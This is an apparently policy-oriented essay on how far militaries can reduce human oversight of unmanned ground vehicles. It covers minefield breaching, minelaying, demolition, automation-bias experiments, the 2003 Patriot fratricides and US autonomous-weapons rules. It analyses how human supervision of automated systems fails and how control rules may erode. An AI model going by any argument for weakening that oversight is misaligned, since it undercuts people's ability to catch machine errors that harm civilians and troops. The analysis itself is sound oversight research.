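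Ukraine's 47th Mechanized Brigade got several of these decisions wrong near the village of Novodarivka in June 2023. *Blocked and Bloodied* (Bajc, 2025) describes how the brigade sent a company with two mine-clearing vehicles to make a single lane. Wheeled armoured trucks bogged down in it. Two Russian tanks then opened fire from 800 metres and destroyed every vehicle, because the brigade had relied on artillery alone to suppress the defenders. A second company tried further west. In its hurry it didn't proof the lane or stay inside it, and all its vehicles were immobilised.

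Autonomous vehicles might have kept to the lane better than hurried drivers did, and fewer people would have died when vehicles were lost. But autonomy wouldn't have corrected the decisions to bring wheeled trucks onto soft ground and to attack without tank support. People made those decisions, so the episode also shows that human judgement can fail badly in a breach.

Smoke also makes remote operation harder. Only 3% of Ukrainian fire missions in that offensive included smoke, partly because smoke stopped headquarters from following its own units by drone. An operator steering a breaching vehicle through cameras, with a drone overhead, would have the same reason to avoid it. Software that could hold the vehicle's course through smoke would help, which is one of the better arguments for giving the vehicle more autonomy.

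Crews also change plans while clearing a lane. The U.S. Marine Corps' *With the 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm* describes four lanes that Marines opened through an Iraqi minefield in 1991. Three of them took 24 minutes. In the other, Sergeant Scott Helms's line charge went off as intended, but his tank still hit a mine halfway through, despite using a mine roller. Captain Craig Baker moved the lane 30 metres to the left and called up another vehicle, but the Marines had to prime its charge by hand.

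Software could probably learn to start again 30 metres to the left, but deciding whether a fourth lane is worth another charge and another vehicle when three are already open is harder. Failed charges are a more practical obstacle. Remote detonation was so unreliable in 1991 that Marines normally set off the charges manually, and an unmanned breaching team would need a dependable substitute for manual detonation.

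### The chance that a lane is clean

Suppose a lane contains *n* mines and the vehicle clears each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that no live mine remains is

$$P = p^{n}$$

| Chance of clearing each mine | Lane with 10 mines is clean | Lane with 30 mines is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

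A machine that clears 95% of mines leaves at least one live mine in four out of ten lanes with ten mines each. The 75% row matches the performance of line charges in the 1991 war, which left about a quarter of the mines intact, according to a Marine Corps study cited by Bajc. Proofing is therefore very important. If a plough then removes 95% of the mines that survive the charge, the chance of a clean lane with ten mines rises from 6% to 88%.

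Real lanes can be worse than the formula suggests, because mines of the same type tend to survive for the same reason. Magnetic mines, for example, may resist a line charge, so nearly all the mines in a lane full of them could survive. During the 2023 offensive, Russian engineers increased the standard depth of their minefields from 120 to 500 metres. A lane that long takes six line charges, because the first clears about 100 metres and each further charge adds only about 85. The engineers also stacked anti-tank mines three high to destroy mine rollers, which are unusable after four to six explosions anyway. Russian forces then used artillery and drones to scatter new mines into lanes that Ukrainian engineers had already cleared.

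Proofing takes time, and the troops waiting to cross may be under fire. The U.S. Army's manual recommends proofing when the danger from leftover mines is greater than the danger of waiting. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a live mine remains, and that such a mine would destroy one vehicle. Proofing would take six minutes, and enemy fire is destroying one waiting vehicle every ten minutes on average. The unit would lose an average of 0.6 vehicles by waiting and 0.4 by crossing immediately.

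Software can do that calculation faster than an officer, but the calculation leaves out the value of the attack, which a wrecked tank may stop by blocking the lane. Somebody has to decide how many soldiers' lives to risk for the attack, and the crews who drive into the lane have good reason to want that person to be a commander who knows why they are going. The commander could decide beforehand, for example by telling the system to open any lane it rates at least 90% likely to be clear of mines. This resembles the advance judgement that Horowitz defends for weapons, and it would work only as well as the system's estimate. An army could also send an uncrewed vehicle as heavy as a tank through first, so that a leftover mine is less likely to kill anyone.

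Clearing land for civilians requires a much higher standard, since a farmer may work the same field for decades. Usually no one is shooting, so there is time to check. *Generic SOPs*, a set of procedures for humanitarian mine clearance, describes two machines that exposed or detonated some anti-tank mines but left all the smaller anti-personnel mines behind, so people still had to clear the whole area. It also warns against accepting developers' claims about new machines without tests, even when governments back the claims. Such machines may be able to drive with very little supervision long before people can safely stop checking the ground behind them.

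### Engineering vehicles in war

Most of the larger unmanned engineering vehicles in Ukraine work behind the front. Besides the Russian Uran-6, Tarasov mentions the Božena 5+, a remotely operated mine-clearing machine that Ukrainian organisations use in rear areas. DOK-ING also supplied Ukraine with 69 MV-10s, which destroy mines by beating and churning the soil and can be controlled from up to 1.5 km away. A DOK-ING specialist told Janes, a defence intelligence company, that the MV-10s worked inside the combat zone but behind the immediate front line. The specialist said all 69 were still operational in May 2026, although one had needed repairs after a drone strike.

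Since Tarasov's article, there still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a larger unmanned engineering vehicle breaching in combat in Ukraine, though the evidence is patchy and armies don't publicise everything they do. Russia reportedly sent one, the Prokhod-1, in 2022, but Tarasov considered the claim unverified. The MV-10s come close. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) describes another near case, in which Ukrainian troops drove an armoured personnel carrier into Russian lines by remote control. But they had packed it with explosives to use as a weapon, so it wasn't doing engineering work.

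Small UGVs do much more near the front, and they have taken on more jobs since Tarasov wrote. The Ukrainian army has shown a remote-controlled robot laying wire obstacles in open ground (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine sends ground robot to string wire obstacles in open*). A soldier in the 3rd Assault Brigade whose unit does the same work told the Milwaukee Independent that "it's tough", because as soon as a robot reaches the front, every enemy attack drone goes after it.

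The wire-laying robots keep engineers out of the open, but people still control them remotely. They are good evidence that a soldier doesn't have to be next to the work, but little evidence on whether the work could continue with nobody in charge. The Ukrainian army expects humans to remain in command while machines take on the most dangerous tasks, according to the Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Unmanned and Robotic Systems*.

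### American breaching trials

The US Army has moved from remote control towards autonomy in about five years. In 2021 it began work on remote control for its Assault Breacher Vehicle, which is based on a tank. Prototypes have cleared obstacles in exercises, according to *How autonomous tech can make combat engineering safer* (Hamilton, 2025), an opinion article by an Army captain who wants more such vehicles.

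In October 2025 the 36th Engineer Brigade tried a more autonomous vehicle at Fort Hood, Texas. It used the heavy, 20-foot (6-metre) tracked vehicle from the RACER programme to tow a line charge on a trailer. Fletcher (2025), in *Army engineers to integrate unmanned DARPA vehicle to clear mines*, reports that the vehicle had never towed a trailer before that month. Its developers had to adjust the driving software so that it wouldn't tip the trailer over.

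Soldiers directed the vehicle by setting waypoints or steering it with an Xbox-style controller. In *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*, Corporal Lameka Bird told Roaten that contractors took about an hour to explain the basics of the interface. Bird, who was already certified to drive the crewed breaching vehicle, compared it to "a video game".

The Army called the vehicle semi-autonomous. According to *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (Davis, 2025), its job was to carry the 1,000-pound (450 kg) charge over rough ground to the firing point. The demonstration is therefore evidence that software can handle part of the approach. DARPA's account gives no measurements of the lane, such as its width or the number of mines left in it, so readers can't judge from it how well the system clears mines.

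Project Sandhills 2.0, held at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026, used cheaper vehicles, Ford F-250 pickup trucks that the company Forterra had modified to drive themselves. Soldiers drew routes on a digital map and sent the trucks to make the breach (Allums, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*). One truck brought up a line charge, and another carried an anti-drone turret. Meanwhile, a separate crew used AI to help search aerial images for hidden mines.

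Colonel Jeff Burges, whose engineer brigade ran the project, told reporters that the days of "a soldier running with a grapnel hook" were over. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) contrasts the pickup trucks with crewed breaching vehicles that cost millions of dollars. An army that can afford to lose several trucks per lane can tolerate more software mistakes, as long as the software never reports a mined lane as clear.

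Allums reports that the trucks cleared the obstacles but gives no figures for attempts, failures or remaining mines. Drones may be a bigger danger to the trucks than mines. Roaten reports in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles* that Army engineers are testing ways to protect breaching vehicles from small attack drones, which could jeopardise a whole breach.

Remote breaching may not always need a ground vehicle. In June 2026, Oregon National Guard engineers used a heavy-lift drone to carry a live Bangalore torpedo, a tube full of explosives, to a wire obstacle. They detonated it and opened a path despite gusts of 25 mph (40 km/h), according to *The US Army goes into the breach* (Sampson, 2026).

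The Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability programme, which the Army announced in July 2026, is meant to turn such experiments into equipment. The Army selected Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI, whose proposals range from self-driving commercial machines to purpose-built robots (John, 2026, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*). Forterra (2026) says its vehicle will scout, clear, proof and mark lanes, which would cover nearly everything in the "reduce" step. The Army will decide whether to produce the vehicles after the assessment in early 2027, and Oliverio reports that breaching is among the autonomous capabilities it wants to field by fiscal 2028. Breaching under fire, beyond the operator's line of sight, is much more ambitious than anything the Army has reported achieving.

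### Laying mines

Once laid, an anti-tank mine needs no operator to fire it, and it can explode under a school bus as well as a tank. Laying a minefield is therefore a use of force against whoever crosses it later, even though the vehicle that lays it has no gun and Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines.

The US Army automated minelaying in a test at Camp Grayling, Michigan, in May 2026 by fitting the Volcano, a mine dispenser from the 1980s, to a driverless truck. The Volcano can lay up to 960 mines in a belt about 1,100 metres long and 120 metres wide. Four soldiers first fired inert canisters from it remotely (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*). The system then laid two minefields at the same time with no human intervention, according to Chambers (2026, *Warfighter milestone*).

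Somebody had presumably chosen both sites before the trucks set off. Choosing them is equivalent to a commander's decision to leave an autonomous gun at a crossroads, and has to take account of the same returning families. An operator usually can't call back a minefield, though it is sometimes possible to stop a gun. American mines of this type normally destroy themselves after a set time, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

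The 1996 version of the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which binds the United States, requires armies to record where they lay mines. They must also give effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

Software may be better than tired soldiers at keeping records. The autonomous Volcano logs the coordinates of its minefields and adds them to the Army's shared digital map. But if jamming has shifted the truck's GPS reading by 200 metres, the map will show the minefield in the wrong place, and Army engineers may later drive into it. A person should compare the record with another source, such as a drone image, before other units rely on it.

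Marking a minefield on a military map doesn't warn people in the nearest village. Software could warn them by text message or recorded broadcast, but a person has to decide whether a warning would reveal too much to the enemy, and whether the danger to civilians means the mines should go somewhere else. Driving the vehicle and laying the mines are fairly easy to automate, but the decision to mine a particular place should stay with a commander who has targeting authority, much as it would for an artillery attack.

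### Bulldozers near homes

Tarasov gives no details of what Israel's unmanned D9 bulldozer did in 2025. A bulldozer needs little supervision when digging a ditch in an empty field, but it can kill a family by pushing down the house they are hiding in, even if its software never selects a person as a target.

Cameras on the bulldozer can't see into a cellar, and neither can a drone overhead or a driver in an armoured cab. Soldiers would have to search the house, or the army would need another reliable way to find out who is inside. People can return after the search, so the operator needs to be able to stop the blade at any point while it is close to the building. The bulldozer should also stop if the link fails there.

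An empty house may still have legal protection. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying army from destroying private property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Driving software can't determine whether a house blocks a necessary route, or whether going round it would be too dangerous. An officer has to decide this, and should record the reason before the bulldozer starts.

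Unmanned bulldozers could also make demolition more common, because a commander has less reason to look for another way forward when flattening a building doesn't put a crew at risk. More civilians could lose their homes as a result, even if fewer soldiers are killed.

### Whether oversight can shrink here first

Most engineering tasks other than mine-laying and demolition involve no decision about whom to attack, so the main objections to autonomous weapons don't apply to them. Engineering work is also easier to test. Testers can bury inert mines, let the vehicle clear a lane and dig up whatever it missed, which is much simpler than staging surrenders to test an armed UGV.

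A lost link may even be a reason to let an engineering vehicle carry on, because a vehicle that stops halfway through a minefield blocks the lane and leaves everyone behind it exposed. If it finishes ploughing, the worst likely result is a lane that nobody should use until someone has checked it.

A failed breach can be disastrous for an entire army. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a force that can't open a lane never reaches the later parts of its campaign plan. Commanders will be reluctant to leave a breach unsupervised, and Tarasov's point about close coordination with infantry and armour fully applies here.

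The case for less oversight therefore depends on the job. Armies could soon stop watching vehicles that dig trenches behind the front, lay wire or tow a charge to its firing point. They could later stop watching vehicles that clear mines in rear areas, provided that someone checks the ground afterwards. In a breach, people will probably still decide when to start and whether the lane is safe long after they stop steering the vehicles.

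Better evidence could change that assessment. If a system opened 29 lanes in a row without leaving a live mine, testers could be 95% confident that at least 90% of its lanes would be free of live mines. A separate team should lay the mines, including stacked ones and types that survive line charges. The testers should jam the link during some runs and disable the leading vehicle halfway through others to see whether the system opens a new lane by itself, as Baker's Marines did in 1991.

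The Army could publish such results from its assessment in early 2027, along with the number of times soldiers had to intervene. Success would justify having one engineer supervise several lanes. Combat would be a harder test. The most convincing result would be for unmanned vehicles to open a series of lanes under fire and for crews to then cross them safely.

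## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

An army that keeps a person in charge of these vehicles relies on that person to notice the machine's mistakes. Experiments and a well-documented combat failure suggest that people often miss them, although trained people do better than untrained ones.

### What a supervisor needs

The supervisor of an armed UGV needs five things at the same time:

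| Requirement | What it means in practice | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A view or report that doesn't come from the software being checked | The operator sees only the vehicle's own camera, with a box already round the target |
| Time | Enough seconds to look, decide and act | The gun fires two seconds after detection |
| Skill | Knowing what the software tends to get wrong | Training covered only routine drills |
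| Authority | Freedom to refuse a target | The commander treats refusals as hesitation |
| A way to stop the machine | A control that works before the next burst | The link is down, or the button stops the wheels but not the gun |

If each of these five conditions were present 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be present only 59% of the time. A shot from an armed vehicle cannot be undone. The supervisor of an engineering vehicle needs the same five conditions but often gets a second chance, because another vehicle can proof a lane before anyone drives through it.

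### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

People can trust a machine's advice too readily (automation bias) or reject it when it deserves trust (algorithm aversion).

Michael Horowitz, who defends the commander's advance judgement, has also studied how people respond to such advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal publication 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten scored ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively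 tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, those who knew least about AI changed an estimated 20% of their answers, compared with 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those who knew most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a machine.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing to follow an adviser described as well tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who listens to AI than about how well a competent operator would check it.

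A follow-up study used people closer to real operators. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for 702 members of the original public sample who were of similar age and had attended university.

In the easier scored rounds, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public group did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public group. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The public group also took the test three years before the cadets did, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

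People who resist bad advice can still miss the AI's mistakes, because they may make the same mistakes themselves. Someone who misidentifies the aircraft and then gets the same wrong answer from the AI has no reason to switch. If people were as accurate in the scored rounds as in practice, the cadets started out wrong about 23% of the time and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one another 8% of the time, so they missed about 31% of the AI's mistakes. The same estimate for the public group is about 66%. These estimates are rough, and the time limit probably made the true figures higher.

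The paper also classes about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice. Only about half the advice was correct, so this would mean that people rejected good advice nine times out of ten. The figure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

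Laboratory tasks like these can show whether advice changes people's answers, because the experimenters know the truth and control the advice. They are a poor guide to how often a soldier would catch a mistake in combat, for several reasons:

- **Length.** The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. Nobody was tired or afraid, and nobody would die if they got it wrong.
- **Frequency of errors.** The adviser was wrong about half the time. A fielded system should be wrong much less often, which may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate.
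- **Order.** Participants gave their own answer before hearing the AI's. A UGV operator usually sees the software's box first.
- **Silence.** The experiment couldn't test whether people notice a target that the machine fails to report.

Most of these differences suggest that real supervisors would do worse. But a crew that works with one vehicle for months can learn how it tends to behave, which nobody can do in 12 minutes.

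### One operator and several robots

In a US Army study, *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), 30 people from the Orlando area supervised either four or eight simulated ground robots while looking for insurgents and roadside bombs. Those with eight robots found significantly fewer targets and reported a significantly higher workload. *Roboleader*, a shorter account of the research, adds that they were significantly less aware of what was going on.

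Participants who had help from software that planned new routes around blocked roads finished about 13% faster but were no better at finding targets. Better driving software may therefore let one person manage more vehicles without making that person better at checking what the vehicles shoot at. The participants were paid volunteers in a simulator, and the robots reflected 2010 technology, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact numbers.

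Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can manage the fan-out. A common estimate is

$$\text{fan-out} \approx \frac{\text{time a vehicle can be left alone}}{\text{time each check takes}} + 1$$

If a vehicle can be left alone for 90 seconds and each check takes 30 seconds, the operator can check three other vehicles before the first needs attention again, for a total of four. A review cited by Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of adding ground robots levels off at four to nine or more robots, depending on their autonomy and the surroundings.

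Four vehicles would keep this operator busy for all of a two-minute cycle, leaving no time to ask a neighbouring unit whether it has people near the target. The estimate shows how many vehicles an operator can keep working, not how many the operator can supervise well. It also leaves out the technicians who maintain the vehicles.

Contact with the enemy lowers the fan-out because the vehicles need attention more often and, with more to understand, each check takes longer. If a vehicle can be left alone for only 20 seconds and a check takes 40, the estimate falls from four to 1.5, so the operator can manage only one vehicle.

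The vehicles may also all need help at once. If an ambush hits four of them and each check still takes 30 seconds, the last one waits 90 seconds, long enough for someone on foot to cover more than 100 metres. Barnes, Chen and Hill make the general point in *Humans and Autonomy* (2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, that these measures are useful only if operators can predict when vehicles will need help. Operators often cannot predict this in combat.

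An army should therefore base the number of vehicles it assigns to each operator on how many that operator can supervise in combat. An operator who supervises eight supply vehicles on a quiet road might have to hand over six or seven of them when shooting starts, and someone would have to be free to take them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, which hit friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but he recalls in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that the warning had no effect.

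*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The first of these aircraft was a British Tornado, which the system misidentified as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

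Commanders then left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. A few days later, radar interference made the system show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

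In the second case, the weapon could fire only after a person acted, and that person acted without realising it would fire the weapon. Such a safeguard is useless if the operator has lost track of the machine's mode. The same could happen with an armed UGV that switches between remote control, holding fire and automatic defence.

The Patriot crews were poorly prepared to supervise the system. Earlier tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training covered little of this. An Army inquiry criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions, and the prevailing culture was to react quickly and trust the system "without question", so crews could hardly be expected to overrule it.

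Boredom made things worse. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens. He also says the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. His account is some of the best evidence that human approval can become a formality, because he spent decades watching crews and still supports automated air defence.

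The remedy also had a serious drawback. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, although no more missiles came.

Eleven engagements, two of them mistaken, are too few to give a reliable error rate. The true rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Patriot crews also judged radar tracks, whereas a UGV operator can often see the target and recognise a child or a tractor. The Patriot case is much stronger evidence about boredom, training and confusing modes, all of which could affect a UGV crew on a long night watch. No one died in a more recent case in Kuwait, described in New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), and its cause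 is too unclear to show much about supervision.

### Faster targeting

Armies are now trying to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. In November 2026 the British Army exercised in Kenya with two GEREON scout UGVs made by ARX Robotics. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that the vehicles identified targets and sent the information to ASGARD, the British Army's AI-enabled targeting network. One battalion also used a GEREON to keep watch over a supply route. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the exercise also connected the scouts with HX-2 attack drones.

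The "ten times faster" figure is ARX's own claim about the whole process of detecting, deciding and acting. West gives no starting time, so it isn't clear which steps became faster. It matters a great deal whether deciding was one of them, because a person may then have less time to check the target. If the process used to take ten minutes, including two for that check, a tenfold speed-up would leave one minute for everything. Even if the machines did their part instantly, the person would have only half as long to check.

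Faster machines can also give people more time. If the enemy will be gone in ten minutes and the scouts' report arrives in one instead of eight, a supervisor has nine minutes to check it instead of two. But the commander may choose to use that time to attack sooner or attack more targets.

American experience suggests that commanders use much of what they gain from targeting software to act faster and strike more targets. Kahn and colleagues describe how Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes rather than hours or days during the war against Iran. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. An American corps had earlier used the software to do with 20 people what a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war needed more than 2,000 to do. Such a reduction also leaves fewer people who might notice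 something odd.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity may make military oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". The British exercise doesn't show whether this is happening. To find out, the army would have to record how long people spent on each target, how many false targets the scouts sent them, and how many of those they rejected.

### What a good supervisor is worth

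If software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong, a supervisor who catches 80% of the mistakes misses 10, and one who catches 20% misses 40. The table compares these two supervisors with a few other possibilities.

| Situation | Wrong proposals | Caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 proposals, supervisor catches 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 proposals, supervisor catches 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
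| 10,000 proposals, supervisor catches 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 1,000 proposals from software with half the errors, supervisor catches 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 proposals from software with a fifth of the errors, no supervisor | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If a tenfold increase in proposals also tires the supervisor, so that they catch 20% of the software's mistakes instead of 80%, the number of errors they miss rises from 10 to 400. Halving the software's errors would help, but not enough to make up for the supervisor's inattention. To remove the supervisor without letting more errors through, an army would need software that makes 80% fewer mistakes if the supervisor had been catching 80% of them, but only 20% fewer if the supervisor had been catching 20%.

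Supervisors can also reject good proposals. A supervisor who refuses 5% of the 950 correct targets turns down about 48, and some of those enemies may go on to kill people. An army that counts only wrongly approved targets will reward supervisors for refusing too many.

One response is to improve the oversight. The Defense Science Board recommended in 2004 that Patriot give operators more control and that crews train on confusing scenarios that include surprises. Barnes and colleagues report that short explanations of a software agent's reasoning reduced misuse of automation in an experiment, while superfluous information hurt performance. An armed UGV could hide the software's label until the operator has recorded a judgement, and its display could show in large letters whether the gun will fire by itself.

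These changes are plausible and fairly cheap, but armies may not follow through on them. Hawley wrote in 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns, that Patriot training was still too short and that the Army moved operators on before they became truly proficient. The same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

The other response is to **rely less on supervisors**. CSIS argues that people can't process data or make decisions fast enough for future unmanned forces, so armies should study how their systems behave and where they fail, and expand autonomy gradually. Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, because operators who tried to control every shot would be overwhelmed. If people can't catch the machine's mistakes, an army could also restrict the machine instead of giving it more freedom, by forbidding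 it to fire at people or limiting where it operates.

The better response depends on how much time the vehicle's job allows. For a gun that shoots down diving drones, testing and a restricted arc of fire will probably save more lives than an approval button. For a gun tracking infantry across a field, it makes more sense to slow the process down and train the operator well. Engineering vehicles often need less watching, as long as someone inspects their work.

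Measuring how many mistakes crews catch would do the most to settle the disagreement. In an exercise, real crews would work full night shifts while the organisers planted known mistakes among the software's proposals, without telling the crews how many. The organisers would vary the number of vehicles and the pace, and try the best available displays and training. A catch rate of about 80% at the pace expected in combat would be a strong reason to invest in oversight. If crews caught only 20% however the work was set up, the army would have little reason to treat their approval as a safeguard.

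About 60 planted mistakes are enough for a trial to measure a supervisor catch rate of 80% to within roughly ten percentage points. If one in 20 of the machine's proposals is wrong, the trial takes 1,200 proposals, or five eight-hour shifts at one proposal every two minutes.

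## Whether rules on human control will hold under military pressure

An army can train its supervisors well and later stop requiring them because of jamming, losses or enemy progress. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons. The existing policy never required a person to approve each shot, so some of the human control that critics fear losing is current American practice rather than a rule.

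### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. A UGV could therefore need a person's approval to fire at infantry but not at a drone.

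The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon either. Horowitz said this to reporters when the Pentagon issued the current version in January 2023, and called the update "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the written one. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require one. The official may have been describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive.

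### How an armed UGV would pass through the review

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the machine-gun vehicle that guards a bend in the road. The Department of Defense provides a flow chart for deciding whether senior officials must review it, which comes down to four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the gun, or will it engage only targets that an operator has selected?
2. Does it only defend crewed vehicles or staffed bases against equipment, such as incoming drones, while an operator supervises?
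3. Does it only defend unmanned vehicles against equipment, again under supervision?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by stalling an engine electronically?

If the answer to any of the four questions is yes, the gun goes through the ordinary purchasing process, which still includes testing and a legal review. For a new gun that can choose to fire at infantry, the answer to all four is no, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

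Three officials must then approve the gun before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and that the way the gun chooses targets accounts for the risk to people who aren't targets. They also check the test plan and a preliminary legal review. The gun needs approval again before the Army fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. By then the Army must have met the directive's requirements for testing, training and controls, and set up a way to detect changes in the gun's surroundings or use.

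An approval covers a particular use. If officials approved the gun for an empty desert border, it would probably need both approvals again before the Army could put it outside a town, or if a software update substantially changed how it chose targets. A commander in the field can't switch on an automatic mode against infantry without specific approval.

The review has gaps. It starts only at formal development, so engineers may let a prototype fire by itself on a range before any senior official has examined it, though sending that prototype into combat would count as fielding. The directive also allows a waiver for urgent military need without defining urgency or limiting how long the waiver lasts.

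The public may not learn how a review went. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress should learn more, because laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, report changes to the directive within 30 days, and submit a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

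### The attempt to rewrite the policy in 2026

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy under which AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive actions. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers of advanced AI for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Although the dispute had little to do with the software in a gun turret, the government's rules matter more if suppliers can't set limits of their own.

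On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum refers to eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to accelerating the use of AI "responsibly". This wording suggests faster approval but does not settle how much human judgement the new directive should require.

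A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American bases or flights (Gallego, 2026). An adversary might also manipulate a weapon to cause such an incident. This is a serious concern for armed UGVs, because in a war on an ally's territory they would drive through its villages and past its troops. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

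The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), a bill, would strengthen checks on weapons that select and attack targets without supervision. The Pentagon's testing director would have to certify such a weapon before the military could field it, and an independent team would first try to jam, deceive and manipulate it. The bill has no waiver for urgent need. It would also require records of how the weapon chose its targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses modelled on aviation safety reporting.

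The bill's requirements for human control are weaker. People would have to be able to supervise and stop weapons, but only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. A company that designed a gun without a remote stop button could argue that its design made one inappropriate. The bill also calls for manual control during electronic jamming, but an operator can't manually control a distant UGV if jamming has cut the link.

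The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June. Liang reports that it includes much of Kelly's bill and would write the existing senior review into law. A defence secretary could then no longer remove the review by rewriting the directive that now requires it. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The testing office would have to check the weapons, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

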